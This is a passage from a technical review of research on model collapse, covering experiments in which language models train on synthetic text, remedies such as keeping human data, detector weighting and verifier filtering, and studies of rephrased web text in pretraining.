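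The team measured quality and variety on 250 texts from each generation. A larger Llama model graded each text's quality from 0 to 100, and a second program measured variety by how far apart the texts were in meaning. The quality grades are rough. On a test set of stories, the same grader's scores correlated only at about 0.5 with human ratings.

On a general collection of tweets, 20 generations did almost no damage when one-sixteenth of the new text was synthetic. The losses in quality and variety grew as the synthetic share rose to one-eighth and one-quarter, then levelled off once it reached a half. Training on one set of Reddit posts reduced both quality and variety, but there was little loss with another set of Reddit posts or with tweets by US senators.

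Wikipedia was the only dataset where the biggest drops came at intermediate synthetic shares. Kovač and colleagues suspect that models learn more readily from synthetic text because similar models wrote it, so it already resembles what they tend to produce. If so, a model trained on a roughly even mixture would learn mostly from the synthetic half, which is in effect a smaller dataset. The team reproduced the pattern in a toy simulation, but only when the simulated learner favoured certain outputs and those outputs were missing from the human data. If they are right, the theorems that give every example equal weight underestimate the harm from mixed data of this kind.

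To find out what made the difference, the team split four of the collections into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran two chains on each, 1,600 in all. Across all the chains, several properties of the human text predicted how much was lost:

- Varied wording went with larger losses of both quality and variety. This was the most consistent predictor.
- Longer texts went with larger losses of quality.
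- Higher-quality text went with smaller losses of both.
- A wider range of meanings went with smaller losses of quality overall, and of variety in some of the collections.

Varied wording hurts while varied meaning helps, possibly because varied wording includes more rare words, which a sample of 4,000 short texts easily misses. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the clusters differed in many ways at once. In a smaller experiment, the team varied quality directly. The best tweets withstood a larger share of synthetic text than the worse ones, but quality made no strong difference on Reddit.

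The most useful result for thinking about the web may be that the damage mostly stayed within one kind of text. In another 200 chains, each model learned from tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia together and wrote all three. The team found 21 statistically significant links between a property of the human text and a later loss, and only three of them connected a property of one kind of text to a loss in another. A web full of synthetic product pages might therefore do little to a model's encyclopedic writing. But the models were small and their training runs were short, so it is uncertain how far this holds.

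The experiment with senators' tweets also showed that a loop can change content without obviously lowering its quality. Neutral tweets gradually replaced strongly partisan ones. The effect on the average political lean depended on the starting point: extreme bias shrank, a moderate left-wing lean grew, and a moderate right-wing lean reversed.

### Models that train on each other's output

A model trained on web text learns from the output of many other models, some of which contain information it lacks. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) simulated this in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* with two or three models at a time, using OPT-350m and the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

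In the two-model version, one model started with science questions and the other with school maths problems. Both also trained on a shared collection of books. In each generation, the models completed prompts from their own specialist datasets, and the results went into a common pool. Each model then trained on 12,500 examples that mixed this synthetic text with its original human data in a fixed ratio. The experiment ran for 15 generations with the two smaller model sizes and eight with the largest.

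The table gives the test loss of the 1-billion-parameter Llama models at the start and after 15 generations, with the human data split equally between books and the specialist set.

| Model and test | Human text only | Half synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 3.0 |
| Maths model on maths | 1.2 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 1.2 → 1.9 |
| Science model on maths | 2.0 → 2.5 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 2.0 → 1.8 |
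| Maths model on science | 3.7 → 4.2 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 3.7 → 3.0 |

With only synthetic text, both models got worse at their own subject, as in the earlier replace experiments, but better at the other's. The science model never trained on the human-written maths data, so its improvement in maths must have come from the maths model's output. With half synthetic text, the models kept nearly all of their skill in their own subject and still improved in the other's. The 3-billion-parameter models and groups of three followed the same pattern.

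The exchange also made the models more alike. Vu and colleagues measured how similar the two models' outputs were in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1. On the science prompts, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 with half synthetic text but fell slightly, to 0.70, with human text only. On the maths prompts, it rose from 0.88 to 0.93 with half synthetic text but fell to 0.79 with human text only.

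Part of this convergence is probably harmless, since two models that have both learned to solve a maths problem should give similar answers. The shared books are a better test of whether the models were losing their individual character, and the evidence from them is weaker. Similarity on the books rose from 0.50 to 0.64 with half synthetic text, but also to 0.59 with none and 0.58 with only synthetic text. Most of the convergence on books therefore came from something other than the exchange, most likely the shared human data. Still, the half-synthetic models became more alike on every kind of prompt while their test loss improved or barely moved, so the change would not have been visible from test loss alone.

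### Larger models and continued pretraining

Most of these studies fine-tuned models on small, specialised datasets. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, came closer to how developers build models. They continued pretraining the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an earlier release from the Allen Institute's series, on the models' own output for three rounds. Each round used one billion freshly generated tokens and no older text.

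The next table shows the results when the models wrote without any prompt. The score is the average over six standard benchmarks, and perplexity is measured on the original pretraining text.

| Round | 7B perplexity | 7B score | 13B perplexity | 13B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11.04 | 59.9 | 9.61 | 65.3 |
| 1 | 11.34 | 59.5 | 9.32 | 64.5 |
| 2 | 11.65 | 58.9 | 9.96 | 64.2 |
| 3 | 11.84 | 58.6 | 10.24 | 63.6 |

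Every result got slightly worse in each round, except the larger model's perplexity in the first. The losses varied by benchmark. The smaller model dropped 3 points on Natural Questions, which tests factual answers to questions people typed into Google, but only 0.4 points on HellaSwag.

Continuing to train a finished model can hurt it regardless of the text used, so Nakamura and colleagues ran a control with one billion tokens from the developers' second-stage training corpus. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose to 60.6, about a point above the version trained on its own output. The 13-billion-parameter model stayed at 65.3, compared with 64.5 for the version trained on synthetic text. This comparison is close to the equal-tokens test, and synthetic text did worse than the developers' corpus at both sizes.

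Prompts slowed the decline in the text itself. The team had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare synthetic passages with passages from the original corpus. Without prompts, the smaller model's text won 11 percent of the comparisons in the first round and 1 percent in the third. When each passage began with 64 tokens from the original corpus, it won 19 percent and 13 percent. Most AI text on the web also begins with something a person supplied, such as a question or a draft, which may keep it from declining as much.

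Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between the variety of the synthetic text and the benchmark scores, and they blame the text's poor quality instead. But they measured variety as the average difference in meaning between passages, and such an average could easily miss the loss of rare facts.

*Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* (Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, 2026) introduced collapsebench, software that automates the whole loop so that researchers can compare designs under the same conditions. In the paper's continued pretraining runs, accuracy fell consistently when the synthetic share was high, as it did in Nakamura's. Selecting the synthetic data in a realistic way reduced the drop but didn't remove it.

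Code models also get worse, even though programs are much easier to check than essays. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) trained models from four families on their own code for five rounds, and all of them fell below their starting scores on two programming benchmarks. Code Llama was relatively stable, while Qwen2.5-Coder and SantaCoder fell sharply in some settings. A model's initial ability did not by itself predict how much it would decline.

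### How much of the damage comes from the loop

Small model size can't fully explain the losses, since the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 lost slightly more on the benchmarks than the 7-billion-parameter version (1.7 points versus 1.3). Both are far smaller than the leading commercial models, and none of these experiments shows how models of that size would change if each learned only from the one before.

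Fine-tuning is a more serious confounder. In the experiment by Vu and colleagues, models trained only on human text also got worse at the other model's subject. In another of their settings, the 1-billion-parameter science model continued training on human-written books alone, and its loss on science questions rose from 2.8 to 4.5. In the matching run with only synthetic text, which included science answers, the loss rose only to 3.1. A model tends to forget a subject that drops out of its training data, whether people or machines wrote the new text. Without a control trained on human text, researchers can easily mistake this forgetting for collapse.

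It also matters whether each generation starts from a fresh model. Gambetta and colleagues, like Nakamura and colleagues, kept training the same model, so damage could build up in its parameters as well as in the text. Kovač and colleagues returned to an untouched base model each time, so damage could pass between generations only through the text. The same is true when developers pretrain a new model on a new crawl. But each fresh base model also brought back its original knowledge, which a model trained from scratch on a contaminated crawl does not have.

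The size of the harm also depends on how a model generates text. Shumailov and colleagues got much worse results when they changed only the penalty for repetition. This is relevant outside the laboratory because ordinary chatbots also often avoid improbable tokens. But a measured decline is specific to the model and sampling settings used.

Having more models in the loop doesn't help by itself. Kovač and colleagues raised the number of models per generation from one to 20 and found the same general pattern, although they used a cruder quality score for this test. In the experiment by Vu and colleagues, the models gained from one another because they had started with different human data. The benefit seems to depend on whether the other models add new information.

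This also explains the part of the damage that recursion causes. A model's output contains its mistakes but no facts about the world that it didn't already have. If a developer adds no prompts, checks or other data, another round of training can add only errors. In a pure replace loop, the deletion test leaves nothing to train on, so the alternative is to stop and keep the current model. For both sizes of OLMo-2, keeping the starting model would have given a better average score than any of the three rounds.

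These experiments don't measure how quickly models trained on web text would decline. Test loss rose by about 0.05 per generation for OPT-125m and 0.02 for the two OLMo-2 models, but all the new training text in both cases was synthetic. When Kovač and colleagues used one-sixteenth synthetic text and fresh human tweets, they saw almost no change in quality or variety after 20 generations.

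## Experiments that keep, mix or filter the data

Most of the experiments described so far discarded the old data in every generation. The argument that discarding it causes the collapse comes mainly from two papers by overlapping teams at Stanford.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained small language models from scratch, which takes more compute than fine-tuning but rules out any knowledge left over from earlier training. They trained on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of very simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment is synthetic. The models were a 9-million-parameter GPT-2 and versions of Llama 2 with 12 to 126 million parameters.

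Each trained model wrote a new dataset the size of the original. A fresh model then trained either on that dataset alone or on that dataset plus all earlier data. The table gives the test loss of the first and fourth models. The "larger replace" runs use only new synthetic text, but as much of it as the accumulated pool would contain, like the control in the regression analysis.

| Model | First model | Fourth, replace | Fourth, larger replace | Fourth, accumulate |
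|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9M) | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 1.74 |
| GPT-2 (9M), temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | – | 1.75 |
| GPT-2 (9M), a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 3.21 | 2.91 | 2.28 |
| Same, three passes over the data | 1.99 | 2.62 | – | 1.87 |
| Llama 2 (12M) | 2.06 | 2.72 | – | 1.94 |
| Llama 2 (126M) | 1.71 | 2.23 | – | 1.59 |

The fourth model was better than the first in every run under accumulate and worse in every run under replace. The tenth GPT-2 model under replace had a loss of 2.91. A sampling temperature of 0.3, which makes a model strongly favour its most probable tokens, raised that loss to 9.85 but made almost no difference under accumulate.

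Kazdan and colleagues then took three tasks that the 2024 *Nature* article had used to demonstrate collapse, and repeated them with both designs.

- **Bell curves.** They fitted Gaussians to between 10 and 1,000 samples per round for 100 rounds. The curves collapsed under replace and stabilised under accumulate, as the mathematics predicts.
- **Kernel density estimation.** They used four standard toy datasets, such as points arranged in circles or a spiral. Test loss climbed quickly under replace and stayed fairly stable under accumulate. In some runs accumulated synthetic data even gave a lower loss than real data alone, because the extra points filled gaps between the real ones.
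- **Fine-tuning.** They trained Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2, a set of about 12,500 instructions and answers from Nvidia. Loss rose over the generations under replace, and the models avoided this when the data accumulated.

The 27-billion-parameter model is far larger than any in the TinyStories experiment, but fine-tuning on 12,500 examples involves much less training than pretraining does. In a lay summary, the team concludes that model collapse is unlikely to constrain future models, because nobody will delete human data from the internet on a large scale. They define collapse as decline to the point of uselessness, so their conclusion doesn't rule out substantial harm short of that.

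### Does extra training hide the harm?

Under accumulate, each model trains on more text than the one before, and the tenth trains on ten times as much as the first. More training usually lowers the loss, so the extra text could hide damage from worse data in these results.

The "larger replace" runs address part of this objection. GPT-2's loss still rose in them, from 1.82 to 2.18, so, as in the regression, the amount of data alone doesn't explain why accumulating works.

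But the same table suggests that extra training explains much of the improvement. One pass over a fifth of the stories gave a loss of 2.56. Adding three synthetic datasets of the same size lowered it to 2.28. Repeating the original text worked better in this run, as three passes over the original fifth lowered the loss to 1.99 with less training overall.

The fixed-budget design tests the objection more directly, because the training sets stay the same size. Kazdan and colleagues tried it on their three tasks and two more, linear regression and pretraining on TinyStories. In all five, the test loss fell between the losses for replace and accumulate. It rose slowly and usually levelled off at a higher value than under accumulate.

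Estimating an average is the simplest case, and it shows why the loss can level off even though the human share of the sample keeps shrinking. Each model now makes two sampling errors, one from training on a random part of the pool and one from generating a finite batch of new data. Both errors enter the pool through the newest batch, which is a smaller share of the pool each generation, so their squared effects shrink as they do under accumulate and add up to a finite total. The last model also has the sampling error of its own training set. If the batches are large, the squared error approaches π²/2 − 2, or about 2.93, times that of the first model.

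| Generation | Replace | Fixed budget | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.65 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.91 | 1.63 |
| Limit | no limit | 2.93 | 1.64 |

The objection is partly right, because growing budgets account for some of accumulate's good results. Without growing budgets, the models are worse, but they still don't keep getting worse indefinitely, at least in these five tasks.

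Error can level off above what human data alone would give, however. In the averaging example, a model trained only on the original human batch would have an error of 1 with the same budget, so the developer would do better to pick out the human examples and train only on those. In the Gemma 2 experiments, Kazdan and colleagues found that when human data was plentiful, removing all the synthetic examples sometimes helped more than doubling the number of human ones did. Both the number and the share of human examples mattered, with the number alone explaining 59 percent of the variation in test loss and the share alone explaining 34 percent.

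### Weighting text by an AI detector

Developers have to recognise synthetic text before they can remove it. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested whether an imperfect detector is good enough. They fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and Hugging Face's SmolLM2 (360 million), on WikiText-2, the Wikipedia collection used in the *Nature* experiment. They trained each generation from the original base model.

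The detector was a small classifier trained on human text and on the output of 27 language models. Its accuracy was about 95 percent on familiar kinds of text, and 86 percent on new subject areas with text from GPT-4, which was not in its training data.

The team didn't simply delete everything the detector flagged. They drew the training documents at random, with a probability that depended on the detector's score. If q is the estimated probability that a model wrote the document, its weight is proportional to

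(1 − q)^b

The exponent b corrects for the detector's tendency to label text as synthetic. At the settings used, b is about 7.5, so a document with q = 0.1 is about 84 times as likely to be drawn as one with q = 0.5. In practice, this weighting comes close to deleting the higher-q documents.

The next table compares perplexity after nine synthetic generations. In the mixed runs, a third of the pool was human text, a third came from the latest model and a third from earlier models. "Top-k" sampling chooses among the 50 most probable tokens.

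| Model and sampling method | First model | Synthetic only | Mixed | Mixed, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, top-k | 29.3 | 48.4 | 31.3 | 29.5 |
| GPT-2, unrestricted | 29.3 | 58.6 | 31.8 | 29.7 |
| SmolLM2, top-k | 13.4 | 19.0 | 14.0 | 13.5 |
| SmolLM2, temperature 0.9 | 13.4 | 23.7 | 14.0 | 13.6 |

Mixing in human text prevented most of the increase in perplexity, and the detector prevented most of the rest. In the synthetic-only runs with beam search, perplexity reached 78 for GPT-2 and 89 for SmolLM2, which confirms that beam search contributed heavily to the *Nature* result.

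Drayson and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the synthetic part of the pool came only from the latest model or from all earlier ones. For GPT-2 with top-k sampling, perplexity ended at 31.9 in the first case and 31.3 in the second. They contrast this with the benefit that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found from accumulating data, and note that their design limits the sample size. The human share was the same in both cases, so keeping the human text seems to be what matters here, and old synthetic text adds little.

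When the pool was half human and half synthetic, detector weighting even beat a perfect detector that removed every synthetic document. The team takes this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. I would be cautious about that reading,

 because the weighted runs also trained for longer. They drew 1.5 times as many documents as the whole pool contained, which is three times the number of human documents, and could use the same document up to ten times. Some of the gain may simply come from rereading human text.

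Both models are small, and the detector processed no text from models newer than GPT-4. A developer filtering a crawl in 2026 has to recognise much better AI writing, so these results probably overstate how well detection would work.

### Selecting text with a verifier

A *verifier* estimates whether a text is good, regardless of who wrote it, whereas a detector estimates authorship. A verifier can be a person, a test program or another model.

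Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, first showed why selection might work. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to compute the eigenvalues (numbers that characterise a matrix) of small matrices. Its answers were within 1 percent of the truth only 20 percent of the time. When it generated 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was right 60 percent of the time, but the one it rated most probable was right only 19 percent of the time. The model could therefore often produce a good answer but could not pick it out.

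How bad can a filter be and still help? Suppose a share p of the synthetic answers is wrong, and the filter keeps a proportion φ of the correct answers and ψ of the wrong ones. Correct and wrong answers then remain in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ, so the correct ones are in the majority if

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues proved that this is the exact breaking point for a family of yes-or-no classification problems with unlimited data. The trained model matches the best possible classifier below that point but learns the opposite of the correct answers above it.

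With no filter, φ and ψ are equal and the limit is 50 percent wrong answers. If a filter misjudges correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the limit is 100 percent minus that rate. A filter that is wrong 30 percent of the time can therefore make data usable when up to 70 percent of the answers are wrong. Any filter that does better than chance raises the limit.

In the eigenvalue task, a filter kept every correct answer and a chosen fraction of the wrong ones. Without filtering, a new model trained on 10 million synthetic answers was less accurate than the model that generated them, despite having 50 times as much training data. Removing every wrong answer nearly doubled the accuracy. The break-even point came when the filter let through roughly 54 percent of the wrong answers.

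That is looser than the formula's limit, which is only 25 percent for a generator that is wrong 80 percent of the time. A likely reason is that many of the "wrong" answers were nearly right, as 67 percent of all answers were within 2 percent of the truth. The tolerable error rate therefore depends on the kind of mistakes the generator makes, so no single figure applies to web text.

For language, the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a large collection of news articles with professional summaries. The model then summarised the articles in the whole training set, and the team used three filters to select which summaries to keep for training.

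- A filter that compared each summary with the professional one worked best. Training on the top eighth of the synthetic summaries even beat training on all the professional ones.
- Llama 2 itself, keeping the summaries it found most probable, produced a model better than the original.
- Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than Llama 2, was about as useful as choosing at random.

A stronger model is therefore not necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 was poor at judging another model's output, while Llama 2 tended to select examples that were easy to learn from. Self-selection also drew on new articles, which added information from outside the model to the training set. The best filter relied on human summaries, which developers usually don't have for text found on the web.

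*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors grow exponentially in recursive training without enough real data. It proposes having models check themselves when real data is scarce.

### Verified training converges on the verifier

Repeating the selection over many rounds introduces a new problem. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* analyses a linear regression in which the verifier uses a slightly wrong estimate of the correct weights. It accepts a synthetic example if the output is close enough to what the estimated weights predict.

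In the first round, the filter removes many of the examples with large random errors. This makes the next fit more stable but also biases it towards the verifier's weights. If the verifier is accurate enough, the gain in stability outweighs the bias. Over more rounds, the random errors shrink, but the fit keeps moving towards the verifier's weights. The paper proves that the fitted weights converge to the verifier's if the amount of verified data keeps growing.

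In an invented example, a model has a single weight whose true value is 0. The weight starts at −0.5, and the verifier's estimate is 0.3. Each round moves the model's weight 30 percent of the remaining way to the verifier's estimate.

| Round | Model's value | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
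| Limit | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The model improves for three rounds, then passes the true value and gets worse. It still ends up better than it started, but with a verifier centred on 0.6 it would end up worse than it started. A stricter verifier changes only how fast the model reaches its end point.

The paper's image experiment began with a generator trained on 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of filtered retraining, its error score was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. The verifier had been trained on those 60,000 images, so much of the improvement came from information passed from the verifier to the generator. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

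The language experiment used SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, to summarise news. Over 15 rounds of retraining, the model's score rose and then levelled off with filtering, but stayed near its starting value without it. Here the verifier compared each summary with a human-written one, so the experiment doesn't test how a biased verifier affects a language model.

*Spend Wisely* (2025), whose experiments include mathematical reasoning, found that performance first improved and then degraded when each round used a constant amount of reward-filtered synthetic data. Increasing the amount each round gave steadier gains, although some runs still declined after very extensive fine-tuning.

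### Two remedies in the news in 2026

*The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, June 2026) reports research suggesting that even tiny amounts of human data may prevent AI models from degrading. The article's summary refers only to "AI", so it doesn't show whether the finding applies to language models.

For transformers, Fu et al. (2025) prove in *A Theoretical Perspective* that a constant proportion of real data is enough for convergence in in-context learning, where a model learns from examples in its prompt. This setting is narrower than training on a web crawl. Preventing collapse is also a modest goal, because under Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula an error can stop growing and still be very high.

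The second report, *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, September 2026), describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Its method is what Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) call truncated cross-entropy in *ForTIFAI*. They tested it on fine-tuned language models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, including a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and on image autoencoders and mixtures of bell curves.

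Truncated cross-entropy relies on a model's tendency to be unusually confident about text it wrote itself. During training, it ignores any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9, so training concentrates on less predictable text. The developer doesn't need to know which documents are synthetic, but the threshold needs to be chosen carefully. In the bell-curve test, a threshold of 0.85 slowed the loss of variance, while 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit.

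Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues ran their language experiments in six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote the entire previous dataset, and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text. By the sixth stage, about a sixth of the data was unaltered human writing, and the oldest part had been rewritten five times. They report that models trained with their method could be trained on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse, which they define as performance falling below a set threshold.

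This delays collapse, as Parker also notes. The test is harsher than the web because it gradually destroys the old human text. Even so, the team couldn't reliably observe collapse in fewer than six stages.

Such remedies can also have side effects. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) finds that focal loss, a related method that reduces the influence of confident predictions, leaves a self-trained model underconfident. Rescaling its probabilities with a single temperature setting mostly corrects this.

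### Losses that remain in mixed data

In every language-model experiment in the two Stanford papers, keeping the original data prevented a runaway rise in test loss. Both papers evaluate their language models mainly by test loss, which is an average and a poor measure of how varied a model's output is.

The clearest sign of a remaining loss comes from a series of models that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on photographs of faces. When generated images replaced the earlier data, the models eventually produced a single face. When the data accumulated instead, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories disappeared. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a real photograph of someone wearing them, so it had kept the ability to represent this rarer feature but seldom used it when generating new faces. Neither paper tests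 whether language models do the same.

Drayson and colleagues measured variety in text with a score that falls when a document repeats phrases of two to four words. Human text scored 89. In the mixed SmolLM2 runs at a temperature of 0.9, perplexity rose by only 4 percent over nine generations, but the variety score fell from 83 to 71. With detector weighting, the score fell only to 80. With synthetic data alone, it fell to 24.

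More variety isn't always better, though. When GPT-2 sampled without restrictions in the mixed runs, its variety score rose from 95 to 97.5, further above the human level, but its text became less like human writing. Some of the extra variety was probably nonsense.

Verification can also narrow a model's output. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* cites earlier theoretical work by Ferbach and colleagues, who showed that repeatedly selecting the outputs people prefer makes a model converge on only the highest-rated kinds of output, raising its average rating but collapsing its diversity.

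## Pretraining runs with synthetic text added on purpose

Many developers deliberately add synthetic text to pretraining data because they expect it to improve their models. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) lists Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers reported using rewritten web pages or gaining from them. Researchers have tested the practice by training models of up to 22 billion parameters from scratch. These tests are much closer to real pretraining than the recursive experiments are, but most cover only one generation of models.

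### Rewriting a page or writing from memory

In *rephrasing*, a language model rewrites a real web page in another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers, using the facts on the page. The alternative is to give the model a topic and let it write from what it learned in training, in which case any facts it gets wrong go into the text. Microsoft popularized this second method by training its Phi models on synthetic textbooks.

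*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta, Virginia Tech and Cerebras, includes samples of encyclopedia-style and question-and-answer rewrites. One source page is an advertisement for a Porsche 911 cooling part that opens with scraps of menu text and gives the product's name three times. The encyclopedia-style rewrite has three clean paragraphs with the same cooling figures and model years. The question-and-answer version also keeps most of the facts, but it turns "Bolts in stock location", which meant that the part bolts into the usual place, into an explanation of where to install the bolts.

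For the textbooks, the generator drafted a ten-chapter outline from a web page and then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. One sample outline, about a baseball team, mistakenly lists the Gulf Coast League as one of the team's training fields. The generator can't check this against the page when it writes the chapter, because the page is no longer in its input.

Rephrasing also leaves facts out. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, extracted facts from Wikipedia articles and checked how many survived two widely used rephrasing recipes, WRAP and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC. In articles with fewer than 20 facts, 82 and 84 percent survived, compared with 61 and 67 percent in articles with 100 or more. The recipes tended to drop minor people and places, table rows and exact dates, so rephrasing loses part of the tail even when the source page contains it.

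The omissions affected what models learned. Wang and colleagues continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 20 billion tokens from each recipe. Its accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, rose from 23.1 percent to 25.7 percent with WRAP and 26.4 percent with Nemotron-CC. It reached 29.8 percent when the generator wrote about each extracted fact in turn.

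### More than 1,000 models

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. Their human text came from Common Crawl and was not filtered for quality. They used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write three kinds of synthetic text, which were encyclopedia-style rewrites, question-and-answer rewrites and textbooks. For each kind, they trained models on data that was 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent synthetic, then measured test loss on Wikipedia articles and on 14 varieties of English writing, such as books, legal texts and medical papers.

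They fitted a scaling law to the results of each mixture. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it is

loss = B / D^β + E

where D is the number of training tokens. B and β describe how the loss falls as data grows, and E is the loss that remains however much data the model sees. Curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion tokens with an average error of 0.4 percent. A similar law for model size was about as accurate. The table combines measured results with what these curves predict for larger runs.

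| Training text | As data grows (1-billion-parameter model) | As models grow (50 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased only | About as good as web text | Falls behind web text |
| 67% rephrased | Clearly better than rephrased text alone | Slightly worse than the 33% mixture |
| 33% rephrased | About as good as the 67% mixture | Better than web text |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse than web text | No better than web text |
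| 67% textbooks | Worse than web text | Worse than the 33% mixture |
| 33% textbooks | Better than web text after about 20 billion tokens | Advantage over web text shrinks |

With large data budgets, a model trained on one-third rephrased text needed only a fifth to a tenth as many tokens to reach the same loss as a model trained on web text alone. The models in each comparison were trained on equal numbers of tokens, so this mixture passed the equal-tokens test, which synthetic text always fails in Bakshi and Chakraborty's mathematical model. Unlike the synthetic text in their model, a rewritten page can be better training material than the original, especially when the original is cluttered with menus.

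Unfiltered web text is a weak baseline, however, because developers normally filter their crawls. Filtering may already provide some of the benefit of rewriting.

The team trained about 400 of the models on a finer range of mixtures to find the best proportions. The best share of encyclopedia-style rewrites was about 30 percent at every scale they tried. For question-and-answer rewrites, the best share fell from about 50 percent towards 30 percent as models and datasets grew. For textbooks, it was often below 5 percent in small runs and rose with scale, but generally stayed below the best share for rewrites.

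Kang and colleagues conclude that rephrased text showed no sign of model collapse, while textbooks showed the pattern that the collapse papers predict. Collapse here means a higher test loss than human text would give after one round of training. Textbooks alone clearly meet that definition, but the mixed runs fit the theory less well. *Strong Model Collapse* predicts that a fixed share of faulty text does the most harm when data is plentiful. The mixture with one-third textbooks instead did worse than web text in small runs and better in larger ones. Its advantage shrank in bigger models, which is consistent with the theory's prediction that model size can make the damage worse.

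The synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than Common Crawl, and its word frequencies were no closer to those of the test texts. The mixtures still gave a lower average loss, though that average could hide a weakness in the tail. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports the plateau that *A Tale of Tails* predicts, in an image classification task with mixed real and synthetic data.

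### Gains over filtered web text

*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) tested rephrasing against a stronger baseline. A quality filter selected the best 7.2 billion tokens from a pool of 72 billion tokens of web text. A small language model then rewrote the whole pool, and the same filter selected the best 7.2 billion tokens of rewrites. One model trained on the selected human text alone and another on equal parts of human text and rewrites, both for 28.8 billion tokens. Good text is scarce in this deletion test, so the model without the rewrites has to train on the same human pages more often.

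The rephraser had only 1 billion parameters. Yu and Xiong trained it with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Outputs scored well if they were higher quality than the original page but kept its meaning, structure and approximate length.

DatologyAI, which sells data curation, tested BeyondWeb, a rephrasing method that is part of its product. It trained models on 60 percent web text and 40 percent rewrites. The two sets of scores in the table use different benchmarks and scales, so only the differences within a row are meaningful.

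| Method | Model size | Web text only | With rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePro | 400 million | 19.0 | 21.7 |
| RePro | 1.4 billion | 28.6 | 29.7 |
| RePro | 2.8 billion | 35.4 | 36.7 |
| BeyondWeb | 1 billion | 50.7 | 57.4 |
| BeyondWeb | 3 billion | 53.5 | 60.8 |
| BeyondWeb | 8 billion | 56.6 | 63.7 |

RePro's relative gain shrank from 14.5 percent in the smallest model to 3.7 percent in the largest. Training the largest model for longer raised its gain to 4.7 percent, so the decline with size may partly reflect how far each run had progressed.

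Older rephrasing methods did less well in the same comparison. WRAP, which used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to rewrite text in an encyclopedia style, lowered the 2.8-billion-parameter model's score from 35.4 to 34.0. Kang and colleagues had used the same Mistral model with a similar prompt and found large gains. The quality of the human text is a likely reason for the disagreement, though the two studies also differ in their mixing ratios and tests. A bland, accurate rewrite improves on an average web page but may be worse than a good page.

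Faithfulness to the source also mattered. Yu and Xiong trained another rephraser, based on a 4-billion-parameter model, with and without the rewards for keeping meaning, structure and length. Without those rewards, the gain for the 400-million-parameter model fell from 2.7 points to 0.5.

BeyondWeb's gains look larger, but its rewrites came from better web pages than those used in the web-only runs. A smaller experiment by the DatologyAI team, which trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, separates the effect of rewriting from that of page quality. Training twice on 10 billion tokens of good web text gave a score of 45.5, while training on them once along with rewrites of the same pages gave 49.2. The full BeyondWeb method reached 50.4. Rewriting therefore accounts for most of the 4.9-point improvement, although the company has an obvious interest in the result.

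The same experiment also tested a much cruder kind of synthetic text, made by giving an 8-billion-parameter Llama model half of each paragraph to continue. A model trained on a mixture of these continuations and human text scored 46.2, the same as one trained on an equal amount of human text alone. Continuations did far more damage in the main *Nature* experiment, which kept no human text. In this experiment, half the training data was human, and the continuations came from an outside model that had been trained on far more text than the new model.

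### Prompts, generators and proportions

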